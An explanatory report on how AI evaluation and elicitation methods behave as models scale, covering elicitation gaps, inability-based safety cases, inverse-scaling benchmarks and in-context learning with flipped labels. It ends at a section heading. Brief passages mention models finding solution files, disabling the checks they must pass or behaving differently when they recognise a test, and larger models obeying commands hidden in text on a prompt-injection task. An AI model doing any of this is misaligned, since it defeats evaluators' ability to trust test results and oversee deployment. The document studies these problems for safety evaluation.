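# How elicitation and evaluation methods change with model scale, and how far old test results can support new safety cases

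## What scale, elicitation and a valid test mean

An evaluation of an AI model is a test that developers, governments or outside researchers run to find out what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, take in text and produce text, so testing one mostly means asking it questions. The result depends on how the tester does this. A model that fails a question at first may answer it correctly when given a few worked examples, a calculator or more attempts.

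Testers have many techniques for getting better performance out of models, which they tried on the models available at the time. Models have changed a great deal since, and while some techniques still work, others now make no difference or make results worse. This matters for safety because developers and regulators use test results to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release, and the evidence that a test method works may come from models several generations older.

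### Testing a language model

The simplest test looks like a school exam. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a post by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen for the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a common method in which testers give the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score. For longer answers, testers write a rubric (a marking scheme) and often have another language model do the marking.

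Even for an exam, the tester has to pick the questions, word the prompt, choose how many examples to put before the question, set how long the model may think, and decide what counts as correct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies, calls the full set of procedures the evaluation protocol. It makes sense to count the inference from the score as part of the protocol too, since a tester can do everything else properly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

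Small choices about scoring can change a test result substantially. Suppose a model solves each question on a test 20% of the time. If the scorer averages over attempts, the expected score is 20%. If the scorer allows ten independent attempts and counts a question as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while the second measures how often at least one of ten does.

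Capability tests measure whether a model *can* do something, such as find a flaw in software. Tests of tendency, which researchers usually call "propensity", measure whether it *does* so when it could do otherwise. A model can have an ability without a tendency to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats the two as separate targets for measurement, as does the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is written for developers of general-purpose AI. The code lists the ability to deceive among capabilities, and a tendency to use abilities in harmful ways among propensities.

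A tendency test has no answer key. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) covers 24 traits, with at least 100 test questions for each. A judge model first threw out responses that gave no evidence about the trait, then scored the rest from 0 to 100. The researchers also tried to push models towards or away from a trait, for instance with a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) or eight examples of the trait. Of 240 such attempts, 24 failed to shift the target trait by the minimum the researchers had set. So even a direct instruction or demonstration does not always bring out the behaviour a tester wants to see.

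### What an elicitation method adds

An elicitation method is any way of getting a model to show what it can do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several for capabilities: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. Another is scaffolding, software around the model that lets it work in repeated steps. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it a little more on examples of the task.

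The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would have. It also describes current methods as often "inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks", which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse them.

The International Network tells testers to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. This standard precaution keeps them from choosing a prompt that only happens to suit the test questions. They could still choose one that happens to suit the model, because the same model answers both sets.

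### The several meanings of scale

"Scale" should mean a model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or training compute (the amount of calculation used to set them). In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) writes that the largest models have billions and possibly trillions of parameters, and shows that training compute has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since the Transformer appeared in 2017. Nearly all current language models are based on the Transformer design.

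Researchers care about these quantities because of the neural scaling laws. If developers increase parameters, data and compute in the right proportions, a model's error at predicting the next word falls smoothly, roughly as $L = aK^{-b}$, where $L$ is the error, $K$ is training compute, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. A smooth fall in this error does not guarantee that scores on any particular test will rise smoothly, let alone that any particular prompt will help equally at every scale.

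People also say "scale" when something else has changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of building and using a model. Pre-training on huge amounts of text produces a base model. Post-training refines it with further examples or by rewarding good outputs. Developers can then let the finished model spend more computation on each question by writing out a chain of thought (its reasoning text) before it answers. Models trained to do this without being asked are called reasoning models. The report attributes the gains of the past decade largely to bigger training runs, and more recent gains to longer thinking and to training models to reason.

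Scale can also mean model generation, as when this year's model is compared with last year's. A new generation usually differs from the old one in several of these respects at once, and it isn't necessarily bigger. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, improving the small model without adding parameters.

Many reported effects of scale mix all these factors together. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) call for attributing a trend to size by using a series of models that differ only in size and in the compute spent on training or answering. Outsiders comparing commercial models usually cannot check this, because developers disclose little about how they build them. Statistical analysis doesn't always solve the problem. Kearns examined existing methods for extracting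 underlying abilities from many test scores and found that the "abilities" were often proxies for parameter count.

A prompt that helped an old model may do nothing for its successor. This could be because the successor is large enough not to need the help, or because post-training has taught it to do what the prompt asked for. If the first explanation is right, the prompt should be useless on every large model, but if the second is right, it should work again on a large base model.

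### The elicitation gap

Write $C(m)$ for the best performance that any method could bring out of model $m$ on a test, and $S(m,e)$ for the score the model gets under elicitation method $e$. Then

$$S(m,e) = C(m) - g(m,e)$$

where $g$ is the elicitation gap. (METR, an organisation that tests AI models, already warned of "elicitation gaps" in its *autonomy evals guide*.) Leaving aside chance and cheating, $g$ is never negative, so a score is a floor under the model's capability. Nobody observes $C$ directly. A better method can raise the floor, but a tester who has run out of ideas has not thereby found the ceiling.

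The gap $g$ depends on both the method and the model, so a prompt alone has no gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a published claim about a model that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR on some agent tasks in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

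Now compare a small model $s$ and a large model $l$ under the same method $A$:

$$S(l,A) - S(s,A) = [C(l) - C(s)] - [g(l,A) - g(s,A)]$$

Keeping the method fixed isolates the difference in capability only if the two gaps are equal. The International Network handles this by treating marking and prompting separately. Testers should always mark answers in the same way, but whether they should also prompt models in the same way depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

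Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100.

| | Plain question | Method A |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small model | 40 | 55 |
| Large model | 85 | 78 |

An evaluator develops method A on the small model, finds that it adds 15 points, and reasonably writes it into the protocol. A year later, the evaluator runs the protocol on the large model, which scores 78. The developer's danger threshold, above which a model needs extra safeguards, is 80, so the evaluator reports the model as below the threshold. But the model scores 85 when it is simply asked the questions, without method A.

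The large model's measured lead over the small one also depends on which of the same four scores are compared. The lead is 23 points with method A, 45 with plain questions, and 30 when each model gets whichever method suits it better. Only the last comparison uses the best available score for each model, and even that may be inaccurate, because an untried method B might raise either model's score.

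More data does not help. Suppose the scores are percentages of correct answers on independent questions. With 200 questions, a 95% confidence interval around 78 runs from about 72 to 84, which includes the threshold, so a careful evaluator would hesitate to call the model safe. With 2,000 questions, it runs from about 76.2 to 79.8, entirely below the threshold, and the evaluator becomes more confident of the wrong answer. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for $g$.

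### Reversing, fading and measuring something else

The benefit of method A for a model is the difference between its score with the method and its score without it:

$$B_A(m) = S(m,A) - S(m,\text{plain}) = g(m,\text{plain}) - g(m,A)$$

In the example, $B_A$ is $+15$ for the small model and $-7$ for the large one. A change of sign like this is a reversal. The term also covers a score that rises with model size and then falls.

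A method fades when $B_A$ shrinks towards zero. The model may now do on its own what the method used to make it do, or the test may have become so easy that it leaves no room for improvement. Often fading only wastes some computation, but it can mislead an evaluator who assumes that method A still closes 15 points of the gap and therefore doesn't try other methods.

The remaining possibility is that the score comes to measure something else. The test then loses what psychologists call construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. A model may have seen the questions in training. It may find a file with the solutions, or switch off the checks that its program was supposed to pass. On a tendency test, it may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly. The score then contains an extra term unrelated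 to the ability or tendency being tested, and the simple equation above no longer holds.

This change is the hardest to notice because scores can keep rising smoothly, and method A can keep beating plain questions by 15 points if the same distortion affects both. An evaluator has to use other evidence, such as transcripts of what the model did or whether the score still agrees with other tests of the same thing.

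High scores can mislead as well as low ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems perform impressively in tests and then worse in real use. An elicitation gap is the reverse, where a test shows less capability than the model has. Both gaps can affect the same model, and they do not necessarily cancel out.

### Safety cases and the dangerous direction of error

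A safety case is an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope (where the argument applies), objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments and evidence. The default assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, usually because it failed tests of it. Balesni and colleagues (2024) described developers as relying mainly on inability arguments.

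An inability argument needs a ceiling on capability, and a test supplies a floor. To get from one to the other takes an assumption about the gap. If the danger threshold is $T$ and the score $S$ is below it, then

$$C < T \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g < T - S$$

In the invented example, $T - S$ is 2 points, but the plain questions show that $g$ is at least 7. The argument therefore fails by at least 5 points, which the evaluator could have discovered with one more run.

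A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. If the score is too high, a developer may add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release for no good reason. If it is too low, the developer may release a dangerous model and document it as safe. The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires its signatories to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and to elicit at least as well as the people who might misuse the model. Tests of tendency carry a similar risk, because failing to provoke a bad behaviour produces the same result as testing a model that doesn't have it.

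A valid test requires more than good elicitation. Balesni and colleagues break a typical capability evaluation into steps: map the abilities that a harmful act would require, write tasks for them, run the tasks, and combine the results into an overall probability. Each step needs its own justification, because an evaluator can miss an ability or write an unrealistic task. Some evaluations test for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that this approach assumes enough time between the two for someone to notice the precursor and stop.

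Balesni and colleagues allow two routes for elicitation. The evaluator either gets performance close to the model's ceiling or knows how to extrapolate from the observed score to the ceiling. The sketch of a safety case by Buhl and colleagues takes something like the second route, with a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding. That is sensible, but if the size of the buffer is estimated from older models, it again raises the question of whether the gaps between their observed scores and their ceilings resemble the new model's gap.

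Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at regular intervals of general capability and treating a drop or plateau in a larger model's score as a reason to investigate. This would catch some reversals, but not the one in the example, because the score under method A rises from 55 to 78. Only revalidation, here meaning a fresh comparison of method A with plain questions on the large model, would show that the method now lowers the score by 7 points.

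## Tasks on which larger models did worse, and trends that turned back (from 2021)

The scores in the example above are invented, but larger models do worse than smaller ones on some real tasks. When researchers began to find these tasks, most of the evidence showed that larger models did better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had documented that prediction error falls smoothly with scale, and scores on most tests improved as it fell.

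Predicting text is not the same as answering questions correctly, though, because people write a lot of things that aren't true.

### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with a prompt encouraging it to be truthful, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, which the researchers called inverse scaling. In GPT-Neo/J, a family similar to GPT-3 but with different training data, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

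TruthfulQA attributes the larger models' false answers to their being better at predicting what people would write, including people's mistakes. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only that you smash a mirror. The second largest said the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The mirror example also shows that the measure counts an empty answer as truthful, so a small model can score well by saying nothing useful. The larger models were more informative. But the scoring of empty answers can't fully explain why larger models did worse, because they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question.

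Another possible problem is that Lin and colleagues dropped some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biases the test against that model. But they didn't do this with GPT-Neo/J, and its larger versions did worse too. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these control questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. So the wording probably wasn't the main cause of the decline. The researchers thought a model five times larger was unlikely to do dramatically better, and they expected more from prompting and fine-tuning.

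### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to collect more cases. Entrants submitted at least 300 test items, a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them, and an argument for why the failure mattered. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting one model family's quirks. The contest models ranged from 1.6 million to 280 billion parameters. Contract workers also answered a sample from each winning dataset and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. This check matters because a dataset with wrong answers marked correct would also show inverse scaling.

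Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes, partly because many entrants had not sufficiently shown real-world consequences.

| Dataset | What the model had to do | Tempting mistake | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence, including its typo | Fix the typo | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quote with a different word | Finish the quote as usual | Strong prior |
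| Redefine | Use a new definition, such as π = 462 | Use the normal meaning | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence containing a command | Obey the command | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Judge the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Call it invalid | Unwanted imitation |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue the pattern | Distractor task |
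| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Overlook the "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Round to that many decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that helps answer a question | Choose a fact already given | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge whether a bet was wise | Judge whether it paid off | Spurious few-shot |
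| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after several examples | Copy the last example's answer | Spurious few-shot |

A strong prior means that the model relies more on what it memorised in training than on the prompt. Unwanted imitation means copying human errors, as in TruthfulQA. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one, which the model does instead. Spurious few-shot examples are solved examples in the prompt whose answers are correct but also fit a wrong rule.

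Hindsight Neglect shows how a model can pick up the wrong rule from a prompt. The prompt contains ten solved examples. In the first, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5, so the bet is worth $0.09 \times 5 - 0.91 \times 900 = -818.55$ dollars on average. He plays and loses, and the stated answer is that he made the wrong decision. In the second, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250, so the bet is worth $173.50 on average. He plays and wins, and the stated answer is that he made the right decision. In the other examples too, good bets win and bad bets lose.

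In the question that follows the examples, David plays a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, an expected value of −$46.70, and happens to win. Playing was still a bad decision, but a model that has picked up the rule "it was right if he won", which fits every example, will get this question wrong. The smallest models more or less guessed. Accuracy dropped below chance at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training compute, presumably because the models had become good enough to notice the rule.

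We can't estimate how common inverse scaling is from the 11 datasets, because people built them to show it and the organisers picked the clearest cases. In one of them, Modus Tollens, the correct answer to every question is "yes", so a small model that always answers "yes" scores 100% without any logical reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and think it explains why accuracy was usually close to 100% or zero.

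### Some of the trends turn back

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same prompts on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance fell with size and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks. It rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra and still worsened with size on the other four. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, except for Prompt Injection, where the figure is the model's error and lower is better.

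| Dataset | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
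| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (error) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

On four of the six U-shaped tasks, performance only partly recovered, and the largest model still did worse than the smallest. Overall, the largest model beat the smallest on only three of the 11 tasks. The smallest model is also an imperfect baseline, because it was trained on 40 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), while the others were trained on 780 billion.

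Wei and colleagues suggest that all 11 tasks contain a distractor. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the real task. A little algebra shows how this makes a U. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model does the real task with probability $t$. If it doesn't, it does the distractor with probability $d$, and otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is then

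$$t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)(1-d)$$

With $t$ and $d$ both at zero, accuracy is 50%. If $d$ rises to 0.6 while $t$ stays at zero, accuracy falls to 20%, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on Hindsight Neglect. If $t$ then rises to 0.9, accuracy reaches 92%.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers call it speculative and didn't test it experimentally. It also gives no model size at which $t$ starts to rise, so it can explain a U-shaped curve only after the curve has been observed.

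### What an example or written reasoning changed

All the PaLM results above used the contest's original prompts. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the scaling curves for the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. But the choice of example could matter a great deal. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4% when each question had its own randomly chosen example, and 0.2% when every question had the same one.

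They also tried an example with a written chain of thought. The largest model's score rose from 61.7% with the plain example to 89.0% with the reasoning on NeQA, and from 47.5% to 83.4% on Into the Unknown. With the reasoning, scores on both tasks broadly rose with model size. However, the largest model's score fell from 72.8% to 32.5% on Sig Figs, and the smallest model's fell from 96.1% to 0.8% on Resisting Correction.

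Those last two drops may exaggerate the harm. For the reasoning runs, the researchers scored the answer the model wrote out, instead of checking which listed option it gave the highest probability. A model that failed to write its answer in the expected form would get no credit. But the largest PaLM's score on NeQA rose from 40% with the original prompt to 89% with written reasoning. The elicitation gap under the original prompt was therefore at least 49 points, and the 40% score greatly understated the model's ability to handle the word "not".

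### Getting worse during training

More training can have the same effect as more parameters. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) studied Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens of text and published copies saved at many points during training. This makes Pythia unusually close to the series that Balesni and colleagues asked for, in which models differ only in size and compute.

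The researchers tested each model at eight points in training, on ten of the prize tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. The largest model got worse during training on eight of the 12 tests. On five of those, including Hindsight Neglect and Memo Trap, larger models consistently lost more accuracy as training went on. On Resisting Correction, the largest model was among the best until late in training, when its performance dropped fairly suddenly, and the smaller models showed no such drop.

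McKenzie and colleagues saw even less orderly behaviour when they tracked Anthropic's models through training. On the Resisting Correction task, the largest model's performance dipped and recovered, then improved and declined again. A developer who tests a partly trained model to save time can't assume that the finished model will behave the same way, even if the only change is more of the same training.

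The four proposed causes were little help in predicting these trends. Michaelov and Bergen found that they did not clearly separate the tasks on which performance got worse during training from those on which it didn't.

### Is it the model or the prompt?

The Pythia study tested different models with the same prompts, and its results show that the model clearly matters. Adding examples to the prompt also made a difference in the PaLM experiments, which kept the models the same. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) makes a stronger claim for the importance of the prompt, arguing that large models often fail simply because they write too much.

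The study covers 31 models and 1,485 problems from five benchmarks that were not designed to make large models fail. On 115 of the problems, models with at most 10 billion parameters scored 66.1% on average, while models with at least 70 billion scored 41.5%. Large models did better on 715 problems, and the rest showed no clear difference or were too easy or too hard to tell the models apart. Hakim then gave the 115 problems to seven models with instructions to be brief, such as a 50-word limit for mathematics. The large models improved from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small ones fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

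Brevity reversed the order on two benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small models' 13.1-point lead became a 7.7-point lead for the large models. On MMLU-STEM, which covers science and mathematics, a 27.3-point lead for the small models became a 15.9-point lead for the large ones. Brevity did not narrow the gap on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where it went from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

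There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- The study selected the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them, and then measured the improvement on the same problems. Some of the original failures were probably bad luck, so almost any change of prompt would have helped. A reworded prompt with no length limit would show how much of the gain comes from this, but the study doesn't include one.
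- The short prompts changed more than the length. On multiple-choice questions, the standard prompt never asked for a letter, yet the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice. The short prompt did ask for the letter.
- Answers could run to at most 512 tokens, so a long solution might have stopped before its conclusion.
- The two reversals rest on 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU-STEM. The "large" group in this experiment also included models with 32 and 67 billion parameters.

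BoolQ is the only benchmark where the short prompt didn't narrow the gap, and its standard prompt already included an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". Hakim suggests that models need to elaborate more when they have to combine information from different sentences. That could be right, but we would also expect this pattern if much of the gain on the other benchmarks came from making answers easier to score.

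So the experiment is good evidence that large models could solve many of the problems they had failed, but weaker evidence that brevity caused the improvement. Hakim describes the two-thirds reduction in the overall gap as an upper bound, because the large models in the experiment tended to overthink more than large models in general.

For a capability test, a failure that disappears under a different prompt is an elicitation gap, whatever the reason. In a test of tendency, such a failure still matters, because most users will not add a solved example or ask for an answer in under 50 words. A model that repeats a superstition in response to a plain question has a real problem, even if a better prompt would fix it. Training a model to follow instructions does not always help either. On the Resisting Correction task, McKenzie and colleagues found stronger inverse scaling in two model families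 that had received such training.

### Newer models on the old tasks

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave mixed results. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen with size across three GPT-3 models and fallen again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. GPT-4 also did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but on Memo Trap it did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

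The most recent published results on the prize tasks seem to come from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, who ran nine of them on three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most results on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were close to perfect. More thinking time usually helped or made no difference, although Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap once it started to reason at length. (The same researchers built new tasks on which longer thinking does lower scores.)

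Newer models have since overtaken these three, and their developers haven't published the three models' sizes. All three also had far more post-training than PaLM. The results therefore show that several of the old failures have gone, but not that increased size removed them.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) also reports inverse scaling in models that process both images and text. It found the effect on 13 kinds of question in at least three of four model families, and in all four on a question type that involves combining several views of a scene. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes a decline in forecasting performance that has not reversed even in the most advanced models, although whether the decline appears depends on the scoring rule.

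### What a fitted trend would have predicted

The PaLM scores make it possible to check how well an evaluator could have forecast the largest model from the other three. The simplest approach is to fit a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of training compute:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10}(\text{compute})$$

The compute figures that Wei and colleagues give for the four models are 0.24, 37, 290 and 2,530, in units of $10^{21}$ operations. Fitting the line to the first three and extending it to the fourth gives these forecasts for a selection of the tasks:

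| Dataset | Forecast for 540B | Actual score | Error in forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modus Tollens | 8 | 76 | −68 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 31 | 88 | −57 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 52 | 91 | −38 |
| Sig Figs | 26 | 60 | −34 |
| Into the Unknown | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Redefine | 54 | 44 | +10 |

Across the ten tasks scored by accuracy, the forecasts are off by 25 points on average, counting the slightly negative forecast for Pattern Match Suppression as zero. Most are too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for an inability argument.

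With only three points, a careful evaluator wouldn't always trust a straight line. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had already recovered from 20% to 45% between the second and third models, a good hint that the trend had turned. But there was no such hint on Sig Figs, where accuracy fell from 41% to 38% and then faster, to 27%. Someone who extended only the last part of that curve would have forecast 15% for a model that scored 60%.

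Scores on Redefine had also fallen, from 72% to 65% to 57%, and they kept falling. An evaluator with only the three smaller models' scores could not have told which of the two tasks' trends would reverse.

On Prompt Injection, an evaluator who had only the smaller models would have made the opposite mistake, concluding that scale was making models safer. The contest models improved with compute up to about $10^{21}$ operations, as they learned to copy the text they were given. Beyond that, they got worse because they began to follow the commands hidden in the text.

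## When wrongly labelled examples began to change the answers (from 2022)

In 2022 researchers had good evidence that wrong answers in the solved examples hardly mattered. This was surprising because larger models picked up the wrong rule in the Hindsight Neglect task even though every example had a correct answer, and examples with wrong answers ought to be even more misleading.

Testers put solved examples in a prompt so that the model can learn the task from them without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each example pairs an input, such as a film review, with a label, such as "positive" or "negative".

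### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) compared prompts with no examples, correctly labelled examples, and randomly labelled examples. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Scores were 0 to 5 points lower with random labels than with correct ones, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

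Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how to format an answer. The model could apparently already distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

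Random labels are a fairly weak test of this reading, although it was reasonable. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, so the examples don't consistently point to any other rule. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% on classification, though it still did better than with no examples. They also ran the two largest models on only six datasets, so there was least evidence for the models where the pattern later changed.

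### Flipping every label

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, used a harsher test. For film reviews, it works like this:

1. Put 16 positive and 16 negative reviews in the prompt as examples.
2. Swap the labels, so that every positive review is marked negative and every negative one positive.
3. Ask the model to label a new review.
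4. Score the answer by the new review's true label.

A model that ignores the swapped labels keeps its usual score, while one that learns the reversed rule perfectly scores zero, because it calls every good review negative and every bad one positive. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score well below that means the model has followed the examples over what it learned in training.

Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right with correct examples. With flipped examples, it follows the reversed rule on a share $f$ of the questions and answers as usual on the rest. If it sorts the reviews equally well either way, its accuracy is

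$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f = a - f(2a-1)$$

Jerry Wei and colleagues tested five model families and averaged the scores over several tasks.

| Family | Parameters | Result with every label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | Fell to chance at most |
| InstructGPT | Not published | The largest model fell from 90.3% to 22.5% |
| Codex | Not published | The largest model fell well below chance |
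| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Fell as low as 31% |
| Flan-PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Did not fall below chance |

The formula gives an $f$ of about 0.84 for the largest InstructGPT model, so the model behaved as if it followed the reversed rule on roughly five questions in six. The small models' scores stayed fairly flat.

Jerry Wei and colleagues attribute the change to scale, but only the three PaLM models allow a clean comparison by size, because they had the same training data and procedure. The researchers count even the largest GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which is close to defining size by the behaviour that size is supposed to explain.

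Flat scores are hard to interpret when $a$ is 50%, because the formula then gives 50% accuracy whatever $f$ is. A model that can't do the task gets the same score whether it follows the examples or ignores them. The largest GPT-3 was at chance on two of the tasks even with correct labels, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both. The small models' flat scores may therefore partly reflect an inability to do the task. On one dataset, where the task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective, models of every size in every family lost accuracy as more labels were flipped.

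### Labels with no meaning

In a companion test, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". These new labels don't contradict what the model has already learned, but it can work out what they mean only from the examples.

Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels were replaced with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models scored around chance, and the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. Medium-sized models could often follow meaningless labels but not flipped ones. One InstructGPT model was up to 74 points better at following meaningless labels than flipped ones, so it could learn a new rule from examples but mostly failed to use one that contradicted its training.

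Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found a similar pattern in GPT-3 and two families of open models. They distinguish task recognition, where the model identifies a task such as sentiment classification and applies what it already knows, from task learning, where it works out a new rule from the pairs of inputs and labels. As models grew, accuracy with random labels, which measures recognition, hardly changed, while accuracy with numbers as labels, which measures learning, rose steeply. Random labels therefore reduced accuracy more in larger models, which would reconcile the 2022 results with the later ones.

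The two studies' results differ for the largest GPT-3, though. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks its performance fell more than any other GPT-3 model's when the labels became meaningless. Pan and colleagues found that it did as well with 16 examples labelled with numbers as with ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The studies used different datasets, prompts and symbols, any of which might explain the difference.

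### Smaller models respond too

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute both the 2022 claim that labels barely matter and the 2023 claim that flipped labels don't affect small models. They measured the probability a model gave to the correct label as well as whether its top answer was right. The probability of an answer can fall sharply while it remains the top answer, and accuracy doesn't show that change.

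On film reviews, random labels lowered the average log likelihood of the correct label by 0.42 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and by 0.51 for the 70-billion-parameter one. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability was multiplied by about 0.66 and 0.60, so the smaller model reacted almost as strongly. The two models differed much more on harder tasks, such as judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing, where the small model was barely better than guessing to begin with.

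Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the 2022 study missed the effect. It measured only accuracy, it stopped at 16 examples although the harm grows with more, it included only one model above 20 billion parameters, and some of its models may have been close to guessing. They found that even the smaller models moved towards the reversed rule when the labels were flipped. But all the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and extra examples eventually stopped helping. Telling the models in words that the labels were flipped helped at first and then made no difference.

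The change from 2022 to 2023 was probably more gradual than it appears from the accuracy figures, because a model's confidence can shift a long way before its answer changes, and accuracy measures only the answer.

### Why size might matter

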